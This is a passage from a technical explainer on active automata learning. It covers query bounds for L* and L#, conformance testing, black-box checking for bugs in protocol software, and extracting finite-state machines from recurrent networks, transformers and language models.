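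To find where a jump landed, the learner has to guess how many steps remain to that state, then send that many a's followed by b. A wrong guess returns only zeros and rules out one landing place, so a single jump can take 49 queries. One query cannot test two jumps, because the first jump leads to the second half of the line, which has no unknown jumps. A counterexample also reveals at most one jump.

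The learner therefore needs 450 × 49 = 22,050 output queries, minus 49 for each failed equivalence query. An algorithm that makes at most 99 failed equivalence queries, as L# does, still needs at least 17,199 output queries in the worst case. The worst case for L# at this size is between 17,199 and 106,000 output queries.

For machines with more inputs than states, the gap nearly closes. Kruger and colleagues show that L# can then need at least

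$$(k-3)\,n(n-1) + (n-1)\log_2\!\left(\tfrac mn - 1\right)$$

output queries. With 101 inputs, 100 states and counterexamples of up to 1,000 inputs, this comes to about 970,500, while kn² + n log₂ m is about 1,011,000. The result also shows that L# can't avoid the log m term, though whether some other algorithm could is an open question. Part of the answer lies with the teacher. The Oxford notes point out that if every counterexample is as short as possible, the number of queries depends only on the size of the machine.

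### Queries, inputs and real machines

Real machines take far fewer queries to learn than the worst case. On models of network protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states, Vaandrager and colleagues found that L# needed between kn and 4kn output queries, or one to four per transition. If that held for a machine with 100 states and 10 inputs, L# would need 1,000 to 4,000 queries. An important reason is that L# can choose each input after seeing the previous output. In step 6 of the coffee machine example, a returned coin identifies the state at once, so the learner can skip the button.

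But a query can be long, and the system takes time to process each input in it. If each of the 100,000 or so queries in the upper bound contains about 1,000 inputs, the learner sends about 100 million inputs. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) reports that current methods may send several million inputs to learn a machine with 31 states and 22 inputs. That count includes the tests that stand in for equivalence queries, and these tests usually account for most of the inputs.

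Counting only queries can be misleading. A method by Roland Groz and co-authors learns machines in which every state is reachable from every other. It never resets the machine, so it uses just one very long output query, along with a few equivalence queries.

### Why both kinds of query are necessary

Without equivalence queries, a learner who knows no limit on the number of states can never be sure it has finished, because infinitely many DFAs agree with any finite set of answers (University of Warsaw lecture notes). Knowing a limit makes the problem finite, but it can still take an impractical number of queries. Angluin points out that a DFA with 42 states can accept a single 40-bit password and reject everything else. Finding that password is the single-exception problem again, so it may take about 1.1 trillion membership queries but only one equivalence query. The learner then needs at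 most a few thousand membership queries to work out the rest of the machine.

A learner using only equivalence queries will eventually succeed if it proposes every DFA in order of size. Angluin (1990) settled an open question by proving, in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, that a polynomial number of these queries is not enough. The proof uses what the paper calls approximate fingerprints. It constructs a set of target machines such that, for any DFA of polynomial size that the learner might propose, there is a short string on which hardly any of the targets agree with the proposal. An adversary answering the queries returns that string as the counterexample. Because the string is a valid counterexample for nearly every target, it rules out very few of them, and more than half are still possible after polynomially many proposals.

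The negative result holds only if the learner has to write each proposal as a DFA of polynomial size, which anyone hoping to use the answer would want anyway. Without that restriction, the halving algorithm from the previous section would need at most about 7,600 equivalence queries for machines with 100 states, 10 inputs and two outputs. It proposes the majority vote of the surviving candidates, and for Angluin's targets no DFA of polynomial size computes that vote.

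### Learning from random examples

A learner that can't choose inputs has to rely on random examples. The 100-state class contains at most 200^1000 machines. A machine that is wrong on more than 5% of sequences from some distribution has less than a 0.95^N chance of fitting N random examples from it. About 104,000 examples therefore make it very unlikely that any such machine fits them all, so any machine that does would meet the PAC standard.

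Finding the smallest DFA that fits a given set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would imply P = NP. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant show that finite automata have no efficient PAC learner, even one whose hypotheses can be programs that look nothing like a DFA, assuming that certain well-known public-key cryptosystems are secure. In such a system, anyone can encrypt messages and so produce as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as they like. A method that learned from these pairs to predict the original from the encrypted version would break the system, and an efficient PAC learner for finite automata would make such a method possible.

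Membership queries remove this obstacle. A learner who can choose inputs can run L* with random examples in place of the equivalence queries, and Angluin showed in 1988 that this meets the PAC standard in polynomial time. An efficient method for learning finite-state machines without choosing any inputs would break widely used encryption.

### Saving queries with prior knowledge

A learner can also do without equivalence queries by assuming more about the machine. Kruger and colleagues examined 46 models of real protocol software and bank cards. A single input was enough to separate any two states in half of the models, and two inputs were enough in more than two thirds. If h inputs are always enough, the learner is sure to find the whole machine by trying every sequence of h + 1 inputs from each basis node, which takes at most nk^(h+1) output queries.

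The coffee machine has h = 2, so this takes at most 24 queries. On a model of DropBear, a program for secure remote logins, with 17 states and 13 inputs, the method took 35,254 queries. Ordinary L# took 114,081, including the tests that replaced equivalence queries. The number of queries rises quickly with h, from 100,000 at h = 2 to a million at h = 3 for a machine with 100 states and 10 inputs. If telling two states apart takes a longer sequence than assumed, the method can return a wrong machine without warning. Kruger and colleagues say the assumption is usually unrealistic in practice.

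Sometimes the learner only needs to classify some strings correctly. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) adapts L# to a teacher who may answer "don't care", and looks for the smallest DFA that is right on all the other strings. This DFA can be far smaller than a full description, but finding it takes more computation, because deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-hard.

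Many systems also have an output that means the session is over. Once a server has closed a connection, for instance, every further message gets an error. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) give the learner a list of such outputs. The learner stops each query at the first error and uses no queries to identify the state after it. The worst-case bound is still O(kn² + n log m), but this version did better than ordinary L# on every benchmark it finished within a limit of a million inputs.

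The savings are much larger if the learner also has a reference, which here is a DFA that describes which input sequences avoid errors. On a 115-state model of a component from a chip-making machine, a learner with a perfect reference needed 8,368 inputs on average, counting resets and tests. After a million inputs, ordinary L# had found only 27 of the states, and the version that knew only the error outputs had found 73. But the researchers extracted the perfect reference from the model they were trying to learn, and they acknowledge that nobody could realistically get one for such a component. For TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, they wrote cautious references by hand from the public specification, and these also saved inputs.

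A learner that assumes its reference is correct never tests the sequences that would expose a mistake in it. One version of the algorithm assumes that every sequence the reference rules out leads to an error. When four transitions in correct TLS references were altered, this version learned the wrong machine in 55.6% of runs. Another version uses the reference only to decide what to try first. It still learns the right machine if the reference is wrong, but on the TLS models it usually needed about as many inputs as the version with no reference.

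## Checking an unknown machine against a specification

L* and L# both rely on a teacher to answer equivalence queries, but real servers and bank cards have no such teacher. The learner has to search for counterexamples with ordinary output queries, either by trying random sequences or by running a systematic set of tests. Someone checking only whether the machine obeys a particular rule can sometimes stop long before that search is finished.

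### Random tests

Angluin replaces each equivalence query with a batch of random inputs. The learner compares the machine's output on each input with the hypothesis's output. Any disagreement is a counterexample, and if there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

As with the spam filter, if the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that q random tests all miss the error is less than (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). The learner may test many hypotheses and could wrongly accept any of them, so these chances have to add up to no more than δ. Angluin allows δ/2 for the first hypothesis, δ/4 for the second and δ/2^i for the i-th. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2^i gives the number of tests for the i-th hypothesis:

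$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil.$$

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and i = 10, this is 100 × (3.00 + 6.93), or 993 tests after rounding up. The first ten hypotheses together take at most 6,813 tests, and usually fewer, because the learner abandons a wrong hypothesis at the first counterexample.

With a 100-state machine, L# may propose up to 100 hypotheses, and checking them can take about 380,000 tests in total. With 10 inputs, the rest of L#'s work takes at most 106,000 output queries, less than a third as many. A learner who knows in advance that there will be at most 100 hypotheses can reduce the number of tests by allowing δ/100 for each hypothesis. Each then takes 761 tests, or about 76,000 in all.

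The guarantee covers only the distribution that the tests come from. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) generate each test sequence by adding random inputs one at a time, with a fixed probability of stopping at each step. If there are ten possible inputs and the stopping probability is 10%, the chance that a sequence begins with a particular series of ten inputs is 0.09^10, or about one in 29 billion. A fault that appears only after that series will almost certainly go undetected, and the learner's hypothesis will still meet the PAC standard. Ye and colleagues also found that the random sequences must be long enough on average to reach the behaviour that matters.

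### Conformance tests

A conformance test is a set of input sequences meant to reveal any difference between an unknown machine and a known one, here the learner's hypothesis. No finite set of sequences can do this for every possible machine, so testers assume that the unknown machine belongs to a particular set, usually all machines with at most a certain number of states. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) calls such a set a fault domain.

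M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found the standard method in the 1970s. Suppose the unknown machine may have up to k more states than the hypothesis. Each test has three parts:

1. A sequence that leads to one of the states in the hypothesis.
2. Any sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs.
3. A sequence that tells the hypothesis's states apart, to check where the machine has ended up.

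In the coffee machine from the previous section, inserting zero, one or two coins leads to the three states, and "coin, button" tells all three apart. If the tester knows that the real machine has no more than three states, then k = 0. Leaving out any test that is just the beginning of a longer one, five remain:

- button, coin, button
- coin, button, coin, button
- coin, coin, button, coin, button
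- three coins, button
- four coins, button

If a machine has at most three states and gives the expected outputs on all five tests, it must match the hypothesis. Allowing for one extra state raises the number of tests to 12, and each further state doubles it. Ten extra states require 6,144 tests, and twenty require about 6.3 million.

The number doubles because the coffee machine has two inputs. With p inputs, each extra state multiplies the cost by p, since the extra states could form a chain that the machine enters only after one particular sequence, and that chain could start from any known state. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, give the cost of the Vasilevskii–Chow method as

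$$O(l^2\, n\, p^{\,n-l+1}),$$

where l is the number of states in the hypothesis and n is the most that the real machine could have. For a 100-state hypothesis with 10 inputs, and leaving out the constant, this is 10 million inputs if there are no extra states and about 10 billion if there may be three. The slides of Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, add that the cost with no extra states has a matching lower bound, so a cleverer method can't avoid it in the worst case.

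Testers seldom have good reason to think k is small. Vaandrager and Melse note that adding one yes/no variable to a program can double its number of states. A learner who has found 100 states and overlooked one such variable could be missing another 100.

### The black-box checking loop

Peled and colleagues considered a customer who must decide whether to accept a system without seeing its design. The customer needs to know whether the system obeys a specification, which is a set of rules about its behaviour, but doesn't need a full description of the system. Their method, black-box checking, combines learning and conformance testing with model checking, which searches a known machine for any run that breaks a rule.

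Model checking is cheap for a machine of this kind. The tool follows the hypothesis and the rule together, with the rule also written as a small automaton, and the time it takes is proportional to pmn, where m is the number of states in the rule's automaton. For 10 inputs, 100 states and a two-state rule, pmn is only 2,000. The method runs as a loop:

1. The learner builds a hypothesis from output queries, using L* or a similar algorithm.
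2. The model checker searches the hypothesis for a violation of the specification.
3. If it finds one, the learner tries that sequence on the real machine. If the real machine breaks the rule too, the bug is genuine and the search is over. If it doesn't, the hypothesis was wrong, and the learner returns to step 1 with a counterexample.
4. If the model checker finds no violation, the learner runs conformance tests, allowing for more and more extra states up to the known limit. A failed test is a counterexample and leads back to step 1. If every test passes, the machine satisfies the specification.

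Suppose the rule for the coffee machine is that two coins followed by the button always produce coffee. The learner's first hypothesis, which never outputs anything, breaks this rule on "coin, coin, button", so the learner tries that sequence on the real machine and gets coffee. In the previous section the teacher had to supply this counterexample, but here the learner finds it with a single query and no searching. The learner goes on to find all three states, the model checker finds no violation, and only the conformance tests are left. There are five if the machine has at most three states, and 6,144 if it could have thirteen.

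The method makes four main assumptions:

- The tester knows an upper bound n on the number of states.
- A reset always returns the machine to the same starting state.
- The tester knows every possible input.
- The machine is deterministic, so the same sequence always has the same result.

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) covers systems that can respond differently to the same inputs. Its learner builds a model with transition probabilities and finds the strategy for choosing inputs that makes a given event most likely in that model. It then runs the strategy on the real system many times to check the predicted probability. The tester gets an estimated probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

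The bound on the number of states also helps check rules that no finite run can break, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", where the reply might still come later. Suppose the machine has at most n states and the tester repeats the same cycle of inputs n + 1 times without getting a reply. The machine must have started two of the repetitions in the same state, so it can go on like this forever, which breaks the rule. Without a bound, r repetitions without a reply show only that the machine either breaks the rule or has more than r states.

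### Combination locks

Peled and colleagues use one of the simplest rules to show how bad the worst case is. The rule is that the machine never deadlocks, meaning it never reaches a state in which no input is possible. In their basic model, the tester observes only whether each input was possible.

A combination lock machine has n states in a row. In every state but the last, one particular input moves the machine on to the next state, and any other input sends it back to the start. The last state is a deadlock. Every input is possible in all the earlier states, so the tester gets no hint of how much of the combination they have right.

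Any method that always gives the right answer needs at least p^(n−1) steps in the worst case:

1. Let the tester face a machine on which every input is always possible. At some point the tester has to stop and declare that there is no deadlock.
2. To open a lock, the tester must enter its n − 1 correct inputs one after another. A test with T inputs contains at most T different runs of n − 1 consecutive inputs.
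3. There are p^(n−1) possible combinations. If T is smaller than that, at least one combination never appears in the test.
4. Now replace the machine with a lock that has this combination. The lock never opens during the test, so every input is possible, just as before. The tester sees the same results, makes the same declaration and is wrong.

For a machine with 10 possible inputs and 11 states, the tester needs at least ten billion steps, which take about 116 days at a thousand steps a second. The obvious method, resetting the machine and trying each combination in turn, takes about 100 billion steps, or three years at the same rate.

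A tester who guesses the combination correctly needs 20 inputs: ten to open the lock and ten more to confirm that no further input is possible. In general, a correct guess takes about n + p steps. Peled and colleagues prove an exponential gap between searching and guessing for black boxes, although nobody has yet proved that P and NP differ. The locks are the single-exception class again, with a secret sequence in place of a secret input. A small change to them extends the lower bound to black-box checking in general.

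The amount of work also depends on whether the machine breaks the rule. Let l be the number of states the machine has after merging any that behave identically. If the machine breaks the rule, the main term in the loop's work is l³p^l, which doesn't depend on the bound n. If the machine obeys the rule, the tester also has to run the conformance tests, which add l³p^(n−l+1). For a five-state machine with 10 inputs and a bound of 11, these terms are 12.5 million and 1.25 billion. Raising the bound to 15 multiplies the second term by 10,000 but leaves the first unchanged, so a cautious bound adds a lot of work only when the machine obeys the rule.

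Most machines are unlike locks. Peled and colleagues show that for almost all machines with randomly chosen transitions and outputs, the loop finds an existing bug in polynomial time. In a random machine with 1,000 states and 10 inputs, a tester can get from the start to any reachable state in a handful of inputs. Even with random machines, a tester who finds no bug still has to run the exponential conformance tests to be certain there is none.

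### Bugs in real software

How well the loop works on real software has to be tested by experiment, because real software is neither random nor built to frustrate testers. For many years there were only isolated results. Karl Meinke and Muddassar Sindhu had reported that, on one elevator system, finding a bug took between 0.003% and 7% of the time needed to learn the whole machine. Most people who combined learning with model checking didn't try to save this time and checked only the final hypothesis.

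Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested the claim on 77 machines. Earlier researchers had extracted 47 from software for Bluetooth, SSH (secure remote logins) and DTLS (a relative of TLS). The other 30 were models of controllers from ASML, which makes chip-making equipment, and came from the industrial track of the 2019 RERS challenge, a contest for verification tools. Each machine came with a list of rules that a finite run can break. They simulated the machines, ran the loop 50 times on each with different random choices, and limited the number of inputs for machines that would otherwise have taken too long.

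In cases where the learner could learn the full machine, finding a bug took on average 3.4% as many queries as learning all of it. Most of the reduction came from conformance testing. The loop used 27.2% as many learning queries as full learning but 1.9% as many testing queries, because it usually found a bug before the long searches for the last few counterexamples.

The loop also found 94% of the rule violations in the RERS machines, many of which are too large to learn in full. One has 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to find all five of the rules it breaks. The loop did much worse on a few machines, including one where it found only three of eight violations.

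The average of 3.4% falls within Meinke and Sindhu's range, although it counts queries and they measured time. But their range doesn't hold for every bug. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, repeated the study with a revised design and reported the spread. The mean was 3%, but in four of the six groups of machines at least one bug took more than 7%, and one in a DTLS server took 53%. These figures cover only the 118 of 310 violations that were in machines the learner could learn completely, and the percentages for the rest are unknown.

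The 2026 version also checks every output against the rules as soon as it arrives, including outputs from conformance tests. If the rule were that the coffee machine never returns a coin, this would catch the violation when the learner first tries a third coin, on the fourth of the eight output queries in the previous section. With this monitoring, the loop needed 21% fewer queries on average.

The revised loop found 304 of the 310 violations, and 96% of the violations in the RERS machines. Both figures include every violation found in at least one of the 50 runs. A single run found 278 on average, or 90%, which is the better guide for someone who plans to run the loop once.

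Pellen and colleagues also compared the loop with a tester that generates tests from the specification alone, without learning about the machine. The tester found 32 of 48 violations with ten times as many tests as the loop had queries, while the loop found all 48. For those 32, the tester sent an average of 127,137 inputs and the loop 1,212. The comparison somewhat favours the loop, because the researchers chose violations that it had already found with moderate effort. The difference is still large, which makes sense because a rule such as "every request gets a response" doesn't include the login steps that have to come before the first request. A tester without a model of the machine has to find those steps by chance.

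### A larger fault domain

Vaandrager and Melse suggest a different assumption for conformance testing. The tester assumes that every state of the real machine is within k inputs of a state reached by one of the hypothesis's access sequences, instead of assuming a limit on the number of extra states.

This allows for far larger machines. One model of the FreeBSD operating system's software for handling internet connections has 55 states and 13 inputs. Allowing for two extra states covers machines with up to 57 states, whereas allowing for states up to two inputs away covers some with as many as 9,309.

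Vaandrager and Melse prove that when the Vasilevskii–Chow method or one of several related methods produces tests for k extra states, those tests also catch every fault in the larger domain. The 6,144 tests for the coffee machine, designed for machines with up to 13 states, therefore also work for machines with up to 4,095, as long as every state can be reached within ten inputs from one of the states that zero, one or two coins lead to.

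Some newer methods lose this guarantee because of how they reduce the number of tests. One of them, SPYH, produces five tests for a two-state turnstile, which together catch every fault in machines with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty five-state turnstile that passes all five tests but goes wrong on "coin, push, coin, push", even though all its states are within one input of familiar ones.

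The new domain doesn't help with combination locks. The last state of the 11-state lock is ten inputs from the start, so the tester has to set k to 10, the same as when counting extra states. In practice k can't be large, because the number of tests still grows as p^(k+1). Some machines in the 2025 and 2026 evaluations have around 200 inputs, so even k = 2 means 8 million input sequences from each known state. Pellen and colleagues suspect that in many of their benchmarks the faulty states are more than two inputs from anything in the specification. How often real faults fall within the new domain is an open question.

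### When the loop finds no bug

Any violation the loop finds is certain, because the tester has watched the real machine break the rule. A run that finds no violation is much harder to interpret.

Checking a rule that holds also takes much longer, because the loop can't stop early. Pellen and colleagues looked at 43 machines that the learner could learn in full and that obeyed at least one of their rules. To finish checking these, the loop needed on average 92% as many queries as learning the whole machine, and in one case 117%.

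Even those figures leave out the last step, which takes the most queries. The conformance tester in the experiments generates random tests without end, and the researchers stopped it once the hypothesis matched the machine, which they could check because they had the machine's full description. Someone testing a real black box would have to decide when to stop without knowing whether the hypothesis was right. An upper limit on the machine's number of states would determine when to stop, but that limit is usually a guess. If it is too low, the loop can approve a faulty machine, and if it is too high, the tests may never finish.

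If a method finds 90% of known violations, a clean run is some evidence that a machine follows a rule. If a tester thinks there is an even chance that the machine breaks the rule, and a run would find the violation nine times out of ten, a clean run lowers the probability to about 9%. But this works only if the machine's bugs are about as easy to find as those in the benchmarks, and there are reasons to doubt that. The 47 models of protocol software were themselves produced by automata learning, so they omit any fault behind a long sequence that the original learner never tried, and the evaluation can't count that fault as missed. The RERS models don't have this problem, because ASML's controller code was generated from known state machines and researchers could prove the learned models correct. However, their rules came from an automatic generator rather than from engineers. The 90% figure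 also doesn't show how likely a run is to find behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden behind a combination.

Without a limit on the number of states, testing can still show that a deterministic machine won't break the rule within a fixed number of inputs after a reset, if no sequence of that length breaks it. With 10 possible inputs, there are 100 million sequences of eight inputs, and trying each one after a reset takes 800 million inputs. Checking every sequence of nine takes 9 billion, and checking every sequence of ten, which is long enough to open the 11-state lock, takes 100 billion.

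## Extracting finite-state machines from neural networks

A neural network acquires its behaviour from training examples, whereas engineers usually design protocol software around a set of states that a learner can expect to find. But from outside, a network that reads a sequence and answers yes or no looks like any other machine with memory. Researchers have used L* to replace the thousands or millions of weights in such networks with a diagram that a person or a model checker can examine.

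### A trained network as the teacher

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. It accepts or rejects the sequence based on the final hidden state, so a membership query is a single run of the network. Equivalence queries need a substitute, as they did for bank cards and servers.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) checks each machine that the L* algorithm proposes against a second, rough machine, made by sorting the network's hidden states into clusters. When the two machines disagree on an input, running the network on that input shows which is wrong. If the proposed machine is wrong, the input is a counterexample for L*; otherwise, the method splits a cluster and restarts the comparison. Every counterexample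 is genuine, but agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that either matches the network.

On a network trained to recognise balanced brackets mixed with letters, this method found ten counterexamples in 400 seconds, while random testing found two. It also exposed errors in a network trained to recognise email addresses, which had correctly classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing of the same network found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

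The method needs white-box access because it reads hidden states. So does its extension to transformers, the architecture behind most modern language models. Transformers don't pass a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the numbers the network computes just before its output. This often recovered the machine that had labelled the training data. The extension failed on Parity, the set of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, because the transformers had learned it only for strings shorter than those in training.

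### The strings a language model can generate

Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, query the model without inspecting its internals. A language model generates strings instead of accepting or rejecting them, so they first need a yes-or-no question about each string. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so asking whether it could ever generate a given string is not useful. But sampling software often removes unlikely tokens first. A rule called min-p, for example, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a fraction p of the most likely token's probability.

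Write C(y) for the set of tokens that survive the cut after the text y. The truncated support of the model is the set of strings it can still generate:

$$L=\{w_1\cdots w_N:\ w_{n+1}\in C(w_1\cdots w_n)\ \text{for}\ 0\le n<N,\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{end}\in C(w_1\cdots w_N)\},$$

where "end" is the token that stops the text. To answer a membership query, the learner checks that each token of the string survives the cut and that the string may end where it does.

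Besides a yes or no for the whole string, this check shows whether the text may stop after each prefix and which symbols may come next. Suppose a model generates balanced brackets nested at most two deep. After "((", the text can't stop, and the next symbol can be ")" but not "(". With an alphabet of s symbols, a string of length N has (s + 1)(N + 1) of these yes-or-no labels, or 33 for a string of ten brackets.

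The labels matter because a model's outputs are all positive examples. Suppose a model generates only strings of 1s, and the learner hypothesizes that the model can generate any mixture of 0s and 1s. No output would contradict this hypothesis, but the labels on any output would, because they show that 0 is not allowed at the start.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that if the model can generate at least one string, some output always exposes a wrong hypothesis in this way. The only hard case is a string z that the hypothesis accepts and the model can't generate. If the model can generate a longer string that begins with z, the labels on that string show that the text isn't allowed to stop at z. Otherwise, some symbol in z is the first after which no completion is possible. The learner can complete the part before that symbol differently, and the labels on the resulting string show that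 the symbol isn't allowed there.

### What the labels cannot do

Some problems that take an enormous number of membership queries become easy with labels. Finding the 40-bit password from the section on L* could take 1.1 trillion ordinary queries. With labels, the first query reveals the first bit, because only one symbol can lead to an accepted string. A second query that starts with that bit reveals the next one, and so on. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that 41 queries are enough.

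A small change makes the problem hard again. Suppose the machine accepts every string that ends in a secret sequence of 40 bits, which takes only 41 states. Any string can be made acceptable by adding the secret to the end, so both symbols are always allowed. Only the labels that show where the string may stop are useful. A query of 1,000 bits has 961 places where the secret could end, so it rules out at most 961 of the 1.1 trillion possible secrets. In the worst case the learner needs more than a billion queries of that length, so exact identification from membership queries alone is still infeasible.

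Random examples labeled with which symbols may come next aren't enough either. Any machine that reads N-bit strings can be turned into one that reads N + 1 bits and accepts if the old machine accepts the first N or if the last bit is 1. Both symbols are always allowed before the last bit, so the only informative label is whether the last bit may be 0, which is the old machine's answer on the first N bits. A learner that could efficiently predict the labels could therefore learn the old machines from ordinary examples, which Kearns and Valiant showed would break well-known cryptosystems.

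### Asking the model to continue

The learner still needs the prefix query. A single continuation is enough to reveal the secret ending, because every string the model generates ends with the secret.

Bhattamishra and colleagues add these queries to L* in an algorithm they call L*nsp, after "next symbol prediction":

1. The learner samples a set of strings from the model, with their labels.
2. The learner builds a hypothesis from membership queries, as in L*, and looks for a sampled string with a label that the hypothesis gets wrong.
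3. If the wrong label is about whether the text may stop, the string up to that point is a counterexample.
4. If the hypothesis allows a symbol that the model doesn't, the learner follows the hypothesis from that symbol to any accepting state. The hypothesis accepts the resulting string, and the model can't generate it.
5. If the model allows a symbol that the hypothesis doesn't, the learner asks the model to continue from that symbol. The result is a string that the model can generate and the hypothesis rejects.
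6. L* uses the counterexample to add at least one state, and the learner returns to step 2. The algorithm stops when the hypothesis gets every label right.

As with L#, the number of states in the smallest correct machine limits the number of rounds. The running time is polynomial, and the result meets the PAC standard for strings drawn from the model itself. That distribution suits anyone who wants to know what the model will generate, but it gives little weight to strings the model rarely produces.

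The number of samples follows from the number of possible DFAs, which is at most 2^n · n^(sn+1) for n states and s symbols. For n = 86, s = 8 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 63,000 sampled strings are enough.

### Small transformers

Real models took far fewer queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers with 8 layers and a width of 512 on 11 regular languages (sets of strings that a DFA can recognise), whose smallest DFAs have between 2 and 86 states. Six were standard benchmark patterns such as "no three 0s in a row", one was Parity, and four were balanced brackets with limited nesting. The 86-state DFA recognises four types of bracket nested up to three deep. It needs one state for each of the 85 possible sequences of open brackets, plus one for strings that can no longer be valid.

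For that language, ten sampled strings gave machines with 37 states on average, and 100 gave 85.6. Machines for all four bracket languages reached near-perfect accuracy within 100 strings. A string counts as correct only if every label on it is right. Ordinary L*, given just a yes or no for each sampled string, failed to recover the bracket languages even with 1,000 strings. About 99.5% of those samples were strings the model could generate, so they gave little information about which strings it couldn't generate. For the largest language, almost 99% of the counterexamples in L*nsp came from step 5, which needs a continuation from the model.

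The transformer trained on Parity generated 1,000 strings, all with an odd number of 1s, as they should have. But some of the labels were wrong, and within ten seconds L*nsp had extracted a machine with 26 states instead of 2. The researchers then compared this machine with the correct one and, in 16 seconds, listed 1,000 strings on which the two differed. The transformer was wrong on 987 of them. One was a string of 14 symbols with two 1s, which the transformer could generate but shouldn't.

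All ten runs on this transformer returned the intended two-state machine with only 100 sampled strings, and three of the ten still did with 1,000. An extracted machine that matches the intended one is therefore weak evidence that the model has no errors, even when the learner can query the model on any string.

### Larger models and larger machines

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested L*nsp on two of Meta's language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which read text byte by byte. They described a regular language in a prompt, gave a few examples and asked for another string, limiting the output to the two relevant symbols and a line break. From 100 samples, L*nsp extracted machines that predicted all the labels on 94% to 100% of new strings.

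These machines were often very different from the ones in the prompt. On Parity, the machine for the larger model had 39 states and matched the model's labels on 98.1% of strings, while the correct two-state machine matched them on only 2.7%. The smaller model tended to accept too many strings, such as those with unclosed brackets, while the larger one tended to accept too few. The results also depend on the sampling software's cut-off. On the pattern "10" repeated any number of times, a slightly looser cut-off raised the smaller model's number of wrong strings from 2 to over 500.

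When there were two types of bracket nested up to four deep, fewer than 30% of the larger model's strings were valid, and the algorithm passed 1,000 states without finding a machine that fitted its samples. Machines extracted from poorly trained small transformers were also large, typically with thousands of states, and some runs hadn't finished after a day. Extraction is quickest on networks that have learned a simple rule well, and a run that keeps adding states is a sign that the network hasn't.

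A large vocabulary makes this worse, because the table in L* has roughly one entry for each combination of state, test string and symbol. With 1,000 states and 1,000 test strings, the table has 2 million entries for a binary alphabet and 100 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Most tokenisers also allow several ways to split the same text into tokens, and the model may treat these splits differently. The extracted machine therefore describes sequences of tokens and can't simply be read as a description of text.

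The learner also needs token probabilities and continuations from a chosen prefix, and most of the newest commercial models don't provide both. For now the method suits small models with small alphabets that a developer can query as often as they like.

### Does a small machine exist?

L*nsp assumes that some finite machine describes the model, and it is practical only if that machine is small. For an RNN on real hardware, such a machine always exists. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that if the hidden state consists of D numbers of k bits each, it has at most 2^(kD) possible values, so a finite automaton with that many states can simulate the RNN. For 100 numbers of 32 bits, that bound has 964 digits.

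The smallest machine equivalent to a network can have far fewer states than the network itself. Weiss and colleagues trained nine RNNs on randomly generated 10-state machines, then extracted a machine from each RNN. Eight of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155.

There is no general way to confirm that a proposed machine is right, at least for idealised RNNs that calculate with unlimited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network, used as a language model, matches a given probabilistic automaton, even if the algorithm can read all the weights. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives a short proof:

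1. Take an automaton with one state that tosses a fair coin at each step, writing "a" on heads and stopping on tails. It generates a string of n a's with probability 1/2^(n+1).
2. An RNN with unlimited precision can simulate any computer program. Build one that runs some program in its hidden state while giving "a" and "stop" equal probability.
3. Connect the output to the neuron that switches on when the program halts, so that the two probabilities then stop being equal.
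4. The network matches the automaton exactly if the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

Real networks round their numbers, so this proof doesn't apply to them, but the practical problem is still hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that, for strings up to a given length, it is NP-hard even to approximate the largest difference between the probabilities the network and the automaton assign to the same string. They say the argument extends to networks with finite precision.

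Extraction can be even harder for transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified transformer in which each attention step picks out a single earlier or later position. An equivalent finite automaton always exists, but for some transformers whose size grows only polynomially with N, it needs on the order of 2^(2^N) states, a 309-digit number when N = 10. The construction relies on a counter that runs up to 2^(2^N), and the shortest string the transformer accepts can be about that long. Every membership query that anyone could feasibly send would then return "no". Having the weights would hardly help, because deciding whether a transformer accepts any string at all is provably intractable in the worst case.

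Nobody has shown that training produces networks like these. But their existence means that a small network does not always have a small finite-state machine, so the only way to find out whether a particular network has one is to try extracting it.

### Machines built from recorded agent runs

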